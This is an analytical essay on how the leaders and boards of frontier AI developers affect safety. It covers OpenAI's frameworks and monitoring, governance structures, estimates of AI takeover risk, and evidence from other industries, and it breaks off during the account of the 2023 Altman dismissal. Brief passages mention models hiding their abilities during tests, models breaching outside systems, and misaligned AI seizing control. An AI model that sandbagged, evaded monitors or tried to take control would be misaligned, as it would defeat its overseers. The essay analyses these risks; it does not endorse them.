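# Leadership of AI developers as a safety variable: governance, competence and incident response at frontier labs

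## How a frontier AI developer decides on safety, and who can overrule whom

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each company must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to keep training, to give to its own staff, and to sell to the public. Governments have begun to regulate how companies make these decisions, but the companies' own executives and directors still make most of them.

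A developer's leadership here means the executives and directors who can start, stop, fund or overrule work that affects safety. Some writers on AI risk think much of the danger depends on who these people are. Testing that idea on real cases requires knowing what these leaders can do and who can stop them.

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Most directors have other jobs, so boards assign subjects such as accounts, pay or safety to committees of a few directors, who examine them in more detail than the full board has time for. A committee has whatever power the board has delegated to it, which may include making decisions or be limited to reviewing information. The chief executive runs the company, and nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of a model in training works for the chief executive.

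### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and promises certain safeguards for any model that has them. The developer tests each new model for these capabilities. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including all five developers above.

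The most demanding promise in these policies is to stop. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had both, while xAI had only the conditions on deployment. (Anthropic has since dropped its pause commitment.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model at the High threshold removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical threshold could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. High capability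 requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what protections would be good enough.

OpenAI writes the framework it must follow, and its leadership decides on changes after hearing its internal advisers. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite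 was still in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model called Astra as the company's first at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

California's Senate Bill 53 now gives some of this legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI meets that requirement through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower threshold for harm than its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, in the voluntary framework. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* to find out who decides about deployment.

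### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's published rules are detailed enough for a reader to follow a single model through the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment.

The risky part of research is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. The proposal is based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear engineering. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the procedure starts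 with a written argument that the run is safe. Another team member then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The file next goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, get access to the file.

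OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. It is unclear how a veto would fit with the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive makes all final decisions.

Once the run is going, the evidence comes mostly from automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives staff well below the chief executive the power to stop work. OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead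 at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

Next, every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations before deployment, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the company's denial. Both sides agree that senior researchers now lead the work by subject. According to OpenAI, the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the change and partly about whether any one team still has an overview of all the risks. TNW gives the best argument for not being too concerned, which is that a central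 risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while people who work closely with the engineers may catch more.

Outsiders also contribute some evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four groups that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. As NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it, the pilot looks much more restrictive.

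The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how well it works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The framework also covers significant new agents that only OpenAI's own staff will use, so these steps can come before any public release.

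All of this is advice. The decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person accepts or rejects the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. They also appoint the advisory group's members for one-year terms, appoint its chair, and control the resources for carrying out the framework. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states "for the avoidance of doubt" that the group has no power to "filibuster".

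Risk management distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria set beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). At OpenAI, the testers and the advisory group analyse the risk and recommend a decision, and the chief executive has the final say on whether it is acceptable. The chief executive also has the final say among management on the criteria, so a new chief executive could change the outcome for the same test results, either by changing the criteria or by making a different decision under the existing ones.

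Under the framework, only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports.

### Formal and effective authority

This arrangement describes formal authority, which is decision-making power written into a charter, contract, policy or law. Effective authority is decision-making power that survives opposition from executives, investors and staff. The two can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows.

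Suppose a company's charter lets a safety committee of four directors block any release, but the committee has no staff of its own. Three days before a launch, the chief executive's office sends the committee a summary reporting that the new model passed its tests. The summary omits that the model failed one cybersecurity test and passed only on a second attempt, under easier settings. One director notices that the cybersecurity page has surprisingly little detail and asks for the raw logs. The analyst who could pull them moved to a product team last month, at the chief executive's request, and won't be free until after the launch. With only a suspicion to justify blocking the launch, the committee lets it go ahead.

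A chief executive who controls the committee's information and staffing largely controls its decisions, even though nobody broke a rule and the committee's formal authority has not changed since Sunday.

Now suppose the director had got the logs and the committee had blocked the launch. Investors complain, engineers talk about leaving, and the chief executive asks the full board to reconsider. If the board lifts the block within a week, the committee again lacked effective authority, but for a different reason. It would have needed directors whom the chief executive could not replace and enough staff support to withstand the pressure, rather than analysts of its own. People can also have effective authority without formal authority. For example, engineers whom the company cannot replace may be able to stop a project by refusing to work on it.

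OpenAI's real arrangements share some features with those of the invented company. When OpenAI made its safety committee an independent board committee in 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can also require reports, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework. These other channels help if directors know what to ask for and employees believe that speaking up is safe.

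### What counts as leadership quality

Leadership quality means how well leaders understand the risks, how much they will give up to reduce them, and how reliably they act on warnings and keep commitments. Outsiders can't observe most of this directly, but they can observe what authority constrains leaders, how competent their decisions are, and how they act when safety requires sacrifices.

Although constraint is strictly a feature of a leader's position rather than of the leader, it belongs in the definition, partly because leaders have some choice about which constraints to accept, and partly because a careful chief executive whom nobody can stop may have a careless successor. The sign of constraint is a decision that the chief executive wanted but someone else blocked, without the block later being overturned. The absence of such a case is weaker evidence against constraint than it looks,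 since none will arise while the board and the chief executive agree.

Detection delay, the time between the start of harmful activity and the developer's recognition of it, is a usable sign of competence. A company that notices within minutes that its model is attacking someone else's computers probably put money and thought into monitoring beforehand, while one that takes months probably did not, or monitored the wrong things. Luck also affects the delay, and some activity is very hard to spot, so a fair assessment compares what the company's leaders knew with what a well-informed leader could have known at the time.

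A developer's conduct, such as delaying a product or keeping a promise, is informative about its commitment to safety only when it loses the company money or ground to a rival and no law or customer has forced it. Every developer will publish a policy, and most will delay a product that doesn't work. Even when a pause meets this test, the motives remain unclear. The pause may reassure investors before a share listing, or the product may have had an ordinary engineering problem as well as a safety problem. A pause that continues after the publicity has faded is better evidence than its announcement.

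A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a founder with full control may understand the risks very well and spend heavily to reduce them, but the company would still score near zero on constraint.

### Who controls the five developers

Whoever can choose the board can eventually change every arrangement described above. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the board in proportion to the shares they hold, though some companies give their founders shares with extra votes. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This legally protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of that purpose, but it requires little of them, because they must weigh the purpose but need not favor it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only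 shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so the public it is meant to benefit cannot.

The table gives the position after OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 and SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors |
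| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Its board, with members elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from investors |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, through his control of SpaceX |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes |

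## Why leadership might determine risk, and the case against

The argument that leadership matters starts from the time and resources that safety measures take. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities delays its release. Protecting its files from theft slows down the people who work on it, and monitoring uses computing power that could train or run something else. Within wide limits, a developer's leaders decide how much of this to do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow a safety framework, but they write it themselves. So if extra precaution lowers the chance of a disaster, and some leaders will accept more of it than others, the choice of leaders changes the risk.

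Almost everyone agrees that safety costs money. People disagree about whether leaders are free to spend it, whether spending it improves safety, and whether governments will make the decision for them.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what a trustworthy project would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, published it with light edits in May 2022. When he wrote it, he complained that no such project existed for anyone to join.

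Much of the list concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. For each dimension, the table gives the lowest grade, which he called "token", and the grade he thought a project would need.

| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
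| Research closure | Staff may keep some ideas from outsiders, at some cost to their careers | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and only people who need a piece of information get it |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not quietly steal the work without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders do not talk about how good it would be to be dictator | Leaders have an explicit long-run commitment to humanity's considered values, and put not destroying humanity first |
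| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI will not do what they want by default | A person able to invent new, deep safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited backing |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

Command covers legal control of the project's work and practical control of a running system. To get from the token grade to the next one, a project would need a contract that transfers control of the technology from the board to the researchers who understand alignment. At the adequate grade, the board would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. At the "excellent" grade, no outside authority could undo the safety measures, but Yudkowsky had no idea how to move towards that without making things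 worse.

He put so much weight on command because he expected the first project to reach AGI to spend at least a year with a system it could not yet safely use to protect the world from the next project. Throughout that year, anyone in control could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe. Afterwards, the same people would hold a veto over every further use of the technology, because a project that kept its AGI deliberately limited could not safely let other projects go ahead with their own.

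This requires effective authority. Yudkowsky applied the requirement to OpenAI's board as it stood in 2017. By his account, Elon Musk had wanted in 2015 to release even superhuman AI as open-source software. Yudkowsky judged that OpenAI would not earn even the token grade if Musk could in practice sway a majority of the directors. Musk left the board in February 2018.

Parts of the list are out of date. DeepMind was then the obvious leader in resources, and Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was further behind on several dimensions. A bigger weakness is that outsiders can't check the dimension he considered hardest. He argued that people with only ordinary caution cannot tell real depth in alignment from confident talk about risk, so a board would not know whom to hire. He said a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, with a partial exception for the researcher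 Paul Christiano. Regulators, and anyone who doubts Yudkowsky's judgement, can't make much use of a standard that depends on his view of a few individuals.

The adequate grades are also so demanding that they barely distinguish one real company from another. Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six. The lower grades are more useful for comparing developers, as is the rule that merging a secretive project with a leaky one produces a leaky project, even if part of it stays secretive.

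### Why organisations fail to pause

Even a chief executive with the right beliefs and full authority might be unable to halt a company's AI development. Plans for safe AI often rely on bootstrapping, in which a developer uses models that people can still control to help make the next generation safe, then repeats the process. This works only if the developer stops whenever the next step looks too dangerous. If it has not worked out how to recognise that point and what everyone would do next, its plan is in effect to continue.

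The moment is hard to recognise because the signs are likely to be ambiguous and the conclusion unwelcome. Every model that causes no trouble also makes the precautions look more excessive. Some rules do exist only to protect the company from blame, and staff who think a rule is one of these will find ways around it.

Suppose a developer halts its main training run on a Thursday because the model may have been hiding its abilities during tests. By Monday, 300 researchers have no work. Their managers can leave them idle, which is demoralising, or find them other projects, which takes time the managers wanted to spend investigating the model. Some of the researchers suspect that layoffs are coming. One team quietly goes back to making training more efficient, which isn't technically part of the halted project but makes the next model more capable. The product division has promised customers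 the new model for the spring and wants a date. Two of the best researchers, who never believed in the danger, take calls from a competitor. If they leave, they take their ideas with them, and the pause that slowed the careful company also speeds up its competitor.

None of these people is behaving badly. The chief executive could have avoided much of the trouble, though mostly in earlier years, by hiring people who accepted that the company might stop, telling them what they would work on if it did, and putting a senior person in charge of preparing for it. A company's leaders can pursue only a few priorities at a time, so if readiness to stop ranks seventh, they will set it aside whenever it conflicts with any of the first six.

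The effect of leadership would therefore show up late. A careful chief executive who takes over during an emergency inherits a predecessor's staff and habits, and a careless one may benefit for some time from a good culture that somebody else built. Judging leaders by what happens during their tenure will give some of them undeserved credit or blame.

### Greenblatt's estimates and what they imply

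In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify how much the willingness to act matters. He described five situations in descending order of political will and estimated each one's chance of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from people.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has no such help. It uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on preventing misalignment, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. Under Plan D, the company as a whole is barely interested, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E applies when almost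 nobody is trying, and the sensible response is to build more political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The total risk is an average over the plans, weighted by how likely each one is:

total risk = p(A) × r(A) + p(B) × r(B) + p(C) × r(C) + p(D) × r(D) + p(E) × r(E)

Here p is the probability that the world ends up in a given plan, and r is the risk of takeover if it does. If someone moves probability from a worse plan to a better one, only two of the five terms change, and the total risk falls by the probability moved times the difference between the two plans' risks.

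For example, suppose Plan E starts with a probability of 30% and Plan A with 5% (made-up figures to illustrate the arithmetic). Together they contribute 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.2285 to the total risk. Moving ten percentage points from E to A reduces their contribution to 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.07 = 0.1605, so the total risk falls by 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points. This reduction doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, because it equals 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.07).

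That is the most any shift of ten points could achieve on these estimates, since A and E are the two extremes. A company's leaders can't create international cooperation by themselves. They can mostly just turn an E into a D or a D into a C, where the difference in risk has to be smaller. If the two plans differed by 30 points, a shift of ten points would lower the total by three. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter most. Plan C also assumes that the careful company has a lead it can give up, which a company in fourth place does not have, even if its chief executive is equally careful.

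Both risk figures are one person's judgement, and nobody has data that could confirm them. Other people in the same field arrive at quite different numbers. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, the write-up of a talk by another researcher, works with a 10–20% chance of takeover, and the speaker recalls once believing the risk to be far higher. (*The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* also contains an apology for having made 10–20% sound low.)

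The calculation also assumes that the risk under each plan stays the same when somebody pushes the world from one plan to another, a flaw that better estimates wouldn't fix. Worlds that reach strong cooperation on their own may differ in other ways, for instance because an early accident made the danger clear to everyone. A world pushed into Plan A by a determined minority might be riskier than 7%.

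### Whether competition chooses the leaders

A chief executive who slows the company down may lose their job. Frontier models are very expensive to train, and the money and chips come from investors and cloud companies that want a return. If a developer holds back a finished model for six months, customers move to a rival, employees who own shares get restless, and investors can refuse more money or press the board for a new chief executive. Even if the chief executive stays, the company may fall behind, leaving the frontier to companies that did not wait. On this view, replacing a bad leader with a good one achieves little, because the same pressure will either shape the new leader's decisions or force them out.

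Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and 2018 respectively, were cautiously optimistic that the company's unusual structure could be a model for others. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their board had earlier dismissed Sam Altman, and OpenAI had reinstated him within days. Anthropic, which had made safety its reason for existing, later dropped its pause commitment, seemingly because of competitive pressure. *AI companies are just companies*, an opinion piece in the Financial Times, predicts more bluntly that whenever profit conflicts with an AI company's principles, profit will win, up to the limits set by law.

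This argument has a lot of merit, but it fits some developers better than others. At Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, founders control the company or its parent, so they could slow down without fear of dismissal. They might lose ground to competitors and a good deal of money, and they may be unwilling to accept those losses. But not slowing down would then be their choice, and the threat of dismissal wouldn't explain it.

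Some precautions also cost far more than others. A six-month delay might ruin a developer that has to raise money every year. Keeping proper logs, staffing the security team, or having a director read the raw test results costs very little and gives competitors little advantage. Some precautions pay for themselves, since customers like models that do what they are asked, and a serious accident would lose a developer customers, staff and political goodwill. Leaders also have some say in how much pressure they will face, because they choose their investors and negotiate the terms.

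The objection is therefore persuasive about long pauses by a single company, but much less so about everyday competence. It also leaves open how much the pressure constrains leaders, because Toner and McCauley wrote "reliably", which allows for leaders who sometimes resist.

### Whether the problem is too hard for leaders to matter

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is the transcript of a September 2021 question session with a mostly anonymous group. One participant asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came from technical difficulties or from the difficulty of getting people to cooperate. He said it came from the technical difficulties. He argued that even if the leading projects cooperated perfectly, they would not know how to align a system powerful enough to stop everybody else, and somebody else would build a dangerous AGI three months or two years later.

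The participant replied that this still sounded like a failure of cooperation, only on a larger scale, because humanity could decide not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he was considering only levels of cooperation that were remotely plausible, and that given those, the problem was technical. Whether someone sees the problem as political or scientific therefore depends largely on whether they think governments could halt AGI development everywhere.

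If Yudkowsky is right, a good chief executive gains only a little time. But his argument in the same discussion still makes good leadership necessary, though far from sufficient. He hoped for an unforeseen technical breakthrough and expected that it would still take time to put into practice. To use it, a project would have to do a lot of work without publishing it or having it stolen, which takes the kind of organisation his six dimensions describe.

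In the 2017 document he pictured the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. In the standard version the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x stands for everything that helps, including the quality of the people in charge. Raising x by one unit lifts a 50% chance to 73%, but a 1% chance to only 2.7% and a 99% chance to 99.6%. Leadership therefore matters a great deal if the technical problem is moderately hard. If the problem is either hopeless or easy, leadership matters very little in absolute terms, although nearly tripling a tiny chance of survival is still worth something. People who agree on how good the leaders are can thus disagree on how much leadership matters if they disagree on how hard the problem is.

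Greenblatt's estimates imply that more effort can substantially reduce the risk, because they differ across the five plans. If no amount of effort could help solve the technical problem, the risk would be the same under all of them. So the two writers disagree less about how companies behave than about how much a few months or years of careful work can achieve, which no study of companies will settle.

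The objection also applies only to the worst outcomes. A developer doesn't need a breakthrough in alignment to notice quickly that a model has broken into another company's computers, or to tell the victim. Harms like that have already happened, and developers have the means to handle them better, but their leaders decide whether to use them.

### Whether law matters more than character

People who trust neither competition nor chief executives tend to favor legal regulation. Airline passengers don't ask about the chief executive's character, because regulators set the standards and can ground the aircraft. Industries with very good safety records, such as aviation and nuclear power, mostly have strict outside oversight, and it is doubtful that their managers would have been so careful without it. Toner and McCauley drew this conclusion for AI and called for regulation to restrain market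 forces.

The form of that oversight isn't settled. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision. The article warns against letting developers hire the people who judge them, and favours compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

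A good law of this kind would limit what a careless leader could do, and it would bind every competitor at once, which no chief executive can do alone. That makes it the best available answer to competitive pressure. Leaders would still matter, because inspectors depend on what companies tell them, at least until they match the companies' expertise, and a developer can technically comply with a rule by filing a report that nobody senior reads. Developers also lobby over the rules, so their leaders' attitude to safety affects the law as well as being affected by it. Until such a law takes effect, those leaders are making decisions under the existing rules.

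### Evidence from nuclear plants and workplaces

Two studies from other industries give an idea of how large the effects of management and of financial pressure might be.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied US nuclear power stations in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of the researchers worked for the federal nuclear regulator and the third for the industry's safety institute. In the summer of 2010 the institute surveyed random samples of staff at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country, and got 2,876 usable responses. Respondents rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 60 for the main analysis, including one that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals at the station. They averaged the answers for each site and compared them with eleven measures of performance, such as emergency shutdowns, inspectors'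 findings and injuries, in the same year and the next.

Sites with a better safety culture did better on six of the eleven measures in 2010 and on seven in 2011, with statistically significant correlations between −0.26 and −0.45. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so culture accounted for 7% to 21% of the variation on those measures. For unplanned reactor shutdowns, the correlation was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011.

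The survey's closest measure of leadership quality was a set of 20 statements about management's commitment to safety, for example that managers reward people who report problems. Scores on these statements had a correlation of −0.44 with the number of inspection findings that pointed to underlying weaknesses, and of −0.34 with unplanned shutdowns. The following year both correlations were weaker and no longer statistically significant. Management commitment scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall culture score, so the study can hardly separate the effect of managers from that of the rest of a plant's culture.

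All 63 sites answered to the same federal regulator, so differences in national law can't explain the differences between them. That counts against the view that good rules make the rest of an organisation unimportant. But Morrow and colleagues warned that their data do not establish cause and effect. A bad year at a plant could easily lower the staff's opinion of its managers. Another reason for caution is that the overall culture score had no significant relationship with the rate of ordinary workplace accidents in either year, so a company can be good at one kind of safety and unremarkable at another.

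The second study, *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017), is about pressure on managers. When a listed company's profit falls even slightly short of what stock analysts predicted, its share price can drop sharply. Caskey and Ozel reasoned that companies that exactly meet the forecast, or beat it by a cent or two per share, are the most likely to have strained to do so. They matched company accounts to the injury records that individual factories, warehouses and shops had reported to the US workplace safety agency.

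UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes Caskey and Ozel's study of 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with over 35,000 observations, each of one workplace in one year. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at firms that met or just beat their earnings forecast and 3.69 at the others. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher under earnings pressure. Their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the difference at roughly 12%.

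They also found signs of how pressure leads to injuries. At the firms under pressure, injuries rose with output per worker, which fits with people working faster or longer. Injuries also rose where firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

This supports the claim that financial pressure erodes safety, though by a moderate amount. It offers less support for the idea that pressure leaves managers no choice. Firms that narrowly missed the forecast presumably felt much the same pressure, but their injury rates were lower. Some may have refused to cut corners, and others may have cut corners and missed anyway. The published comparison can't distinguish these cases, but it doesn't seem to show that every manager responds alike.

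Forces outside the firms changed the result. Among the firms under pressure, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a strong union presence, and 4.8% lower in states where workplace injury insurance was expensive. Firms that relied more on government contracts, which often go only to bidders with good safety records, also had fewer injuries. These findings support the case for relying on law and institutions, and the insurance result is directly relevant to the proposal to make AI developers buy liability cover.

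Scrutiny by investors may sometimes improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where internal governance is weak and unions are rare. Analysts can set targets that tempt managers to cut corners, but they can also ask questions that make cutting corners harder. Perhaps AI developers would benefit from investors who ask about security at every meeting, even if they also want growth.

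### What does not carry over to AI

The biggest difference is that both studies count outcomes common enough for statistics, while the AI disasters that worry people most have never happened. Nuclear researchers use unplanned shutdowns as a stand-in for accidents because decades of engineering have shown how one can lead to the other. Nobody has an equally good account of which small failures at an AI developer come before a large one.

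A nuclear plant is also well understood, and much of its safety consists of following procedures. A frontier developer discovers its models' abilities partly by testing, so its staff may follow every procedure and still miss a danger no one has thought of yet. Relative to discipline, understanding the risk probably matters more in AI than at a nuclear plant.

The people at risk also differ. When a worker is injured, the employer faces insurance premiums, lost time and trouble with recruitment, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries where these costs were lower. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall mostly on people with no connection to the developer, who could not all be compensated even if the company survived. The developer therefore has a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe than an employer has to prevent injuries. However, Caskey and Ozel left heavily regulated companies out of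 their sample, which makes it a somewhat better match for AI developers than for nuclear plants.

Finally, there are only five developers to compare, whereas the earlier studies covered 63 power stations and 868 firms. Even if leadership explained a fifth of the variation in the developers' safety, which would be near the top of the range for culture at the nuclear plants, five data points would be too few to detect it, so the evidence has to come from the details of individual decisions.

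### Telling leadership from incentives

The presence of careful leaders at a careful company is, by itself, weak evidence that leadership determines risk. Investors may have chosen those leaders because caution suits the company's customers, so that incentives came before leadership, or the leaders may have chosen the investors. Separating the effects of leadership and incentives requires cases where one changed and the other did not.

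The clearest evidence that leadership matters would come from a chief executive leaving unexpectedly, through illness for example, while the company's finances, competitors and legal duties stayed the same. If the company then changed how it treated safety staff or responded to warnings, leadership would be the likely cause. Ordinary dismissals are weaker evidence, because boards tend to replace a chief executive when circumstances have already changed. If the same leaders relax a safeguard soon after a rival releases a stronger model, or tighten it the month a new law takes effect, incentives explain the change better than the leaders' character does.

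Comparing companies can help when they face similar problems at about the same time. Two developers whose models get into someone else's systems both have reason to limit the embarrassment. If one finds the breach within hours and warns the victim, while the other takes months and says as little as possible, their shared wish to avoid bad publicity doesn't explain the difference. Money still could, since a richer company can afford better monitoring. So the comparison has to include how much each company had to spend and whether its leaders had turned down requests for more money.

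Leaders' effect on safety may also depend on their incentives. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos of how easily managers could travel from headquarters to a company's other sites. Easier travel was normally associated with fewer workplace violations, but it was associated with more when managers were under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. Evidence from quiet periods will therefore tend to make leaders look better than they are, and their decisions close to a launch or a funding round are a better guide to how they handle risk.

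Internal records would be the most direct evidence. They could show that several people with the authority to decide faced the same commercial pressure and disagreed about what to do. If the chief executive's likely successors argued for the choice that was made, replacing the chief executive would probably have changed nothing. If they argued against it and lost, the decision depended on who was in charge.

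## OpenAI's board: the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman and the structure since

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. The episode is the clearest test so far of whether formal authority over a frontier developer works in practice.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board governed both, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. After three directors left, six remained: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam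 D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four could remove the other two.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, at about noon Pacific time, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, who was in Las Vegas and had five to ten minutes' notice. "I got fired by surprise on a video call", he later wrote in a post reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #10*. The public announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, without an example: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

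On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return, including Microsoft and Thrive Capital, according to Bloomberg News. Thrive was leading a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The Verge reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman come back, but missed the deadline for doing so.

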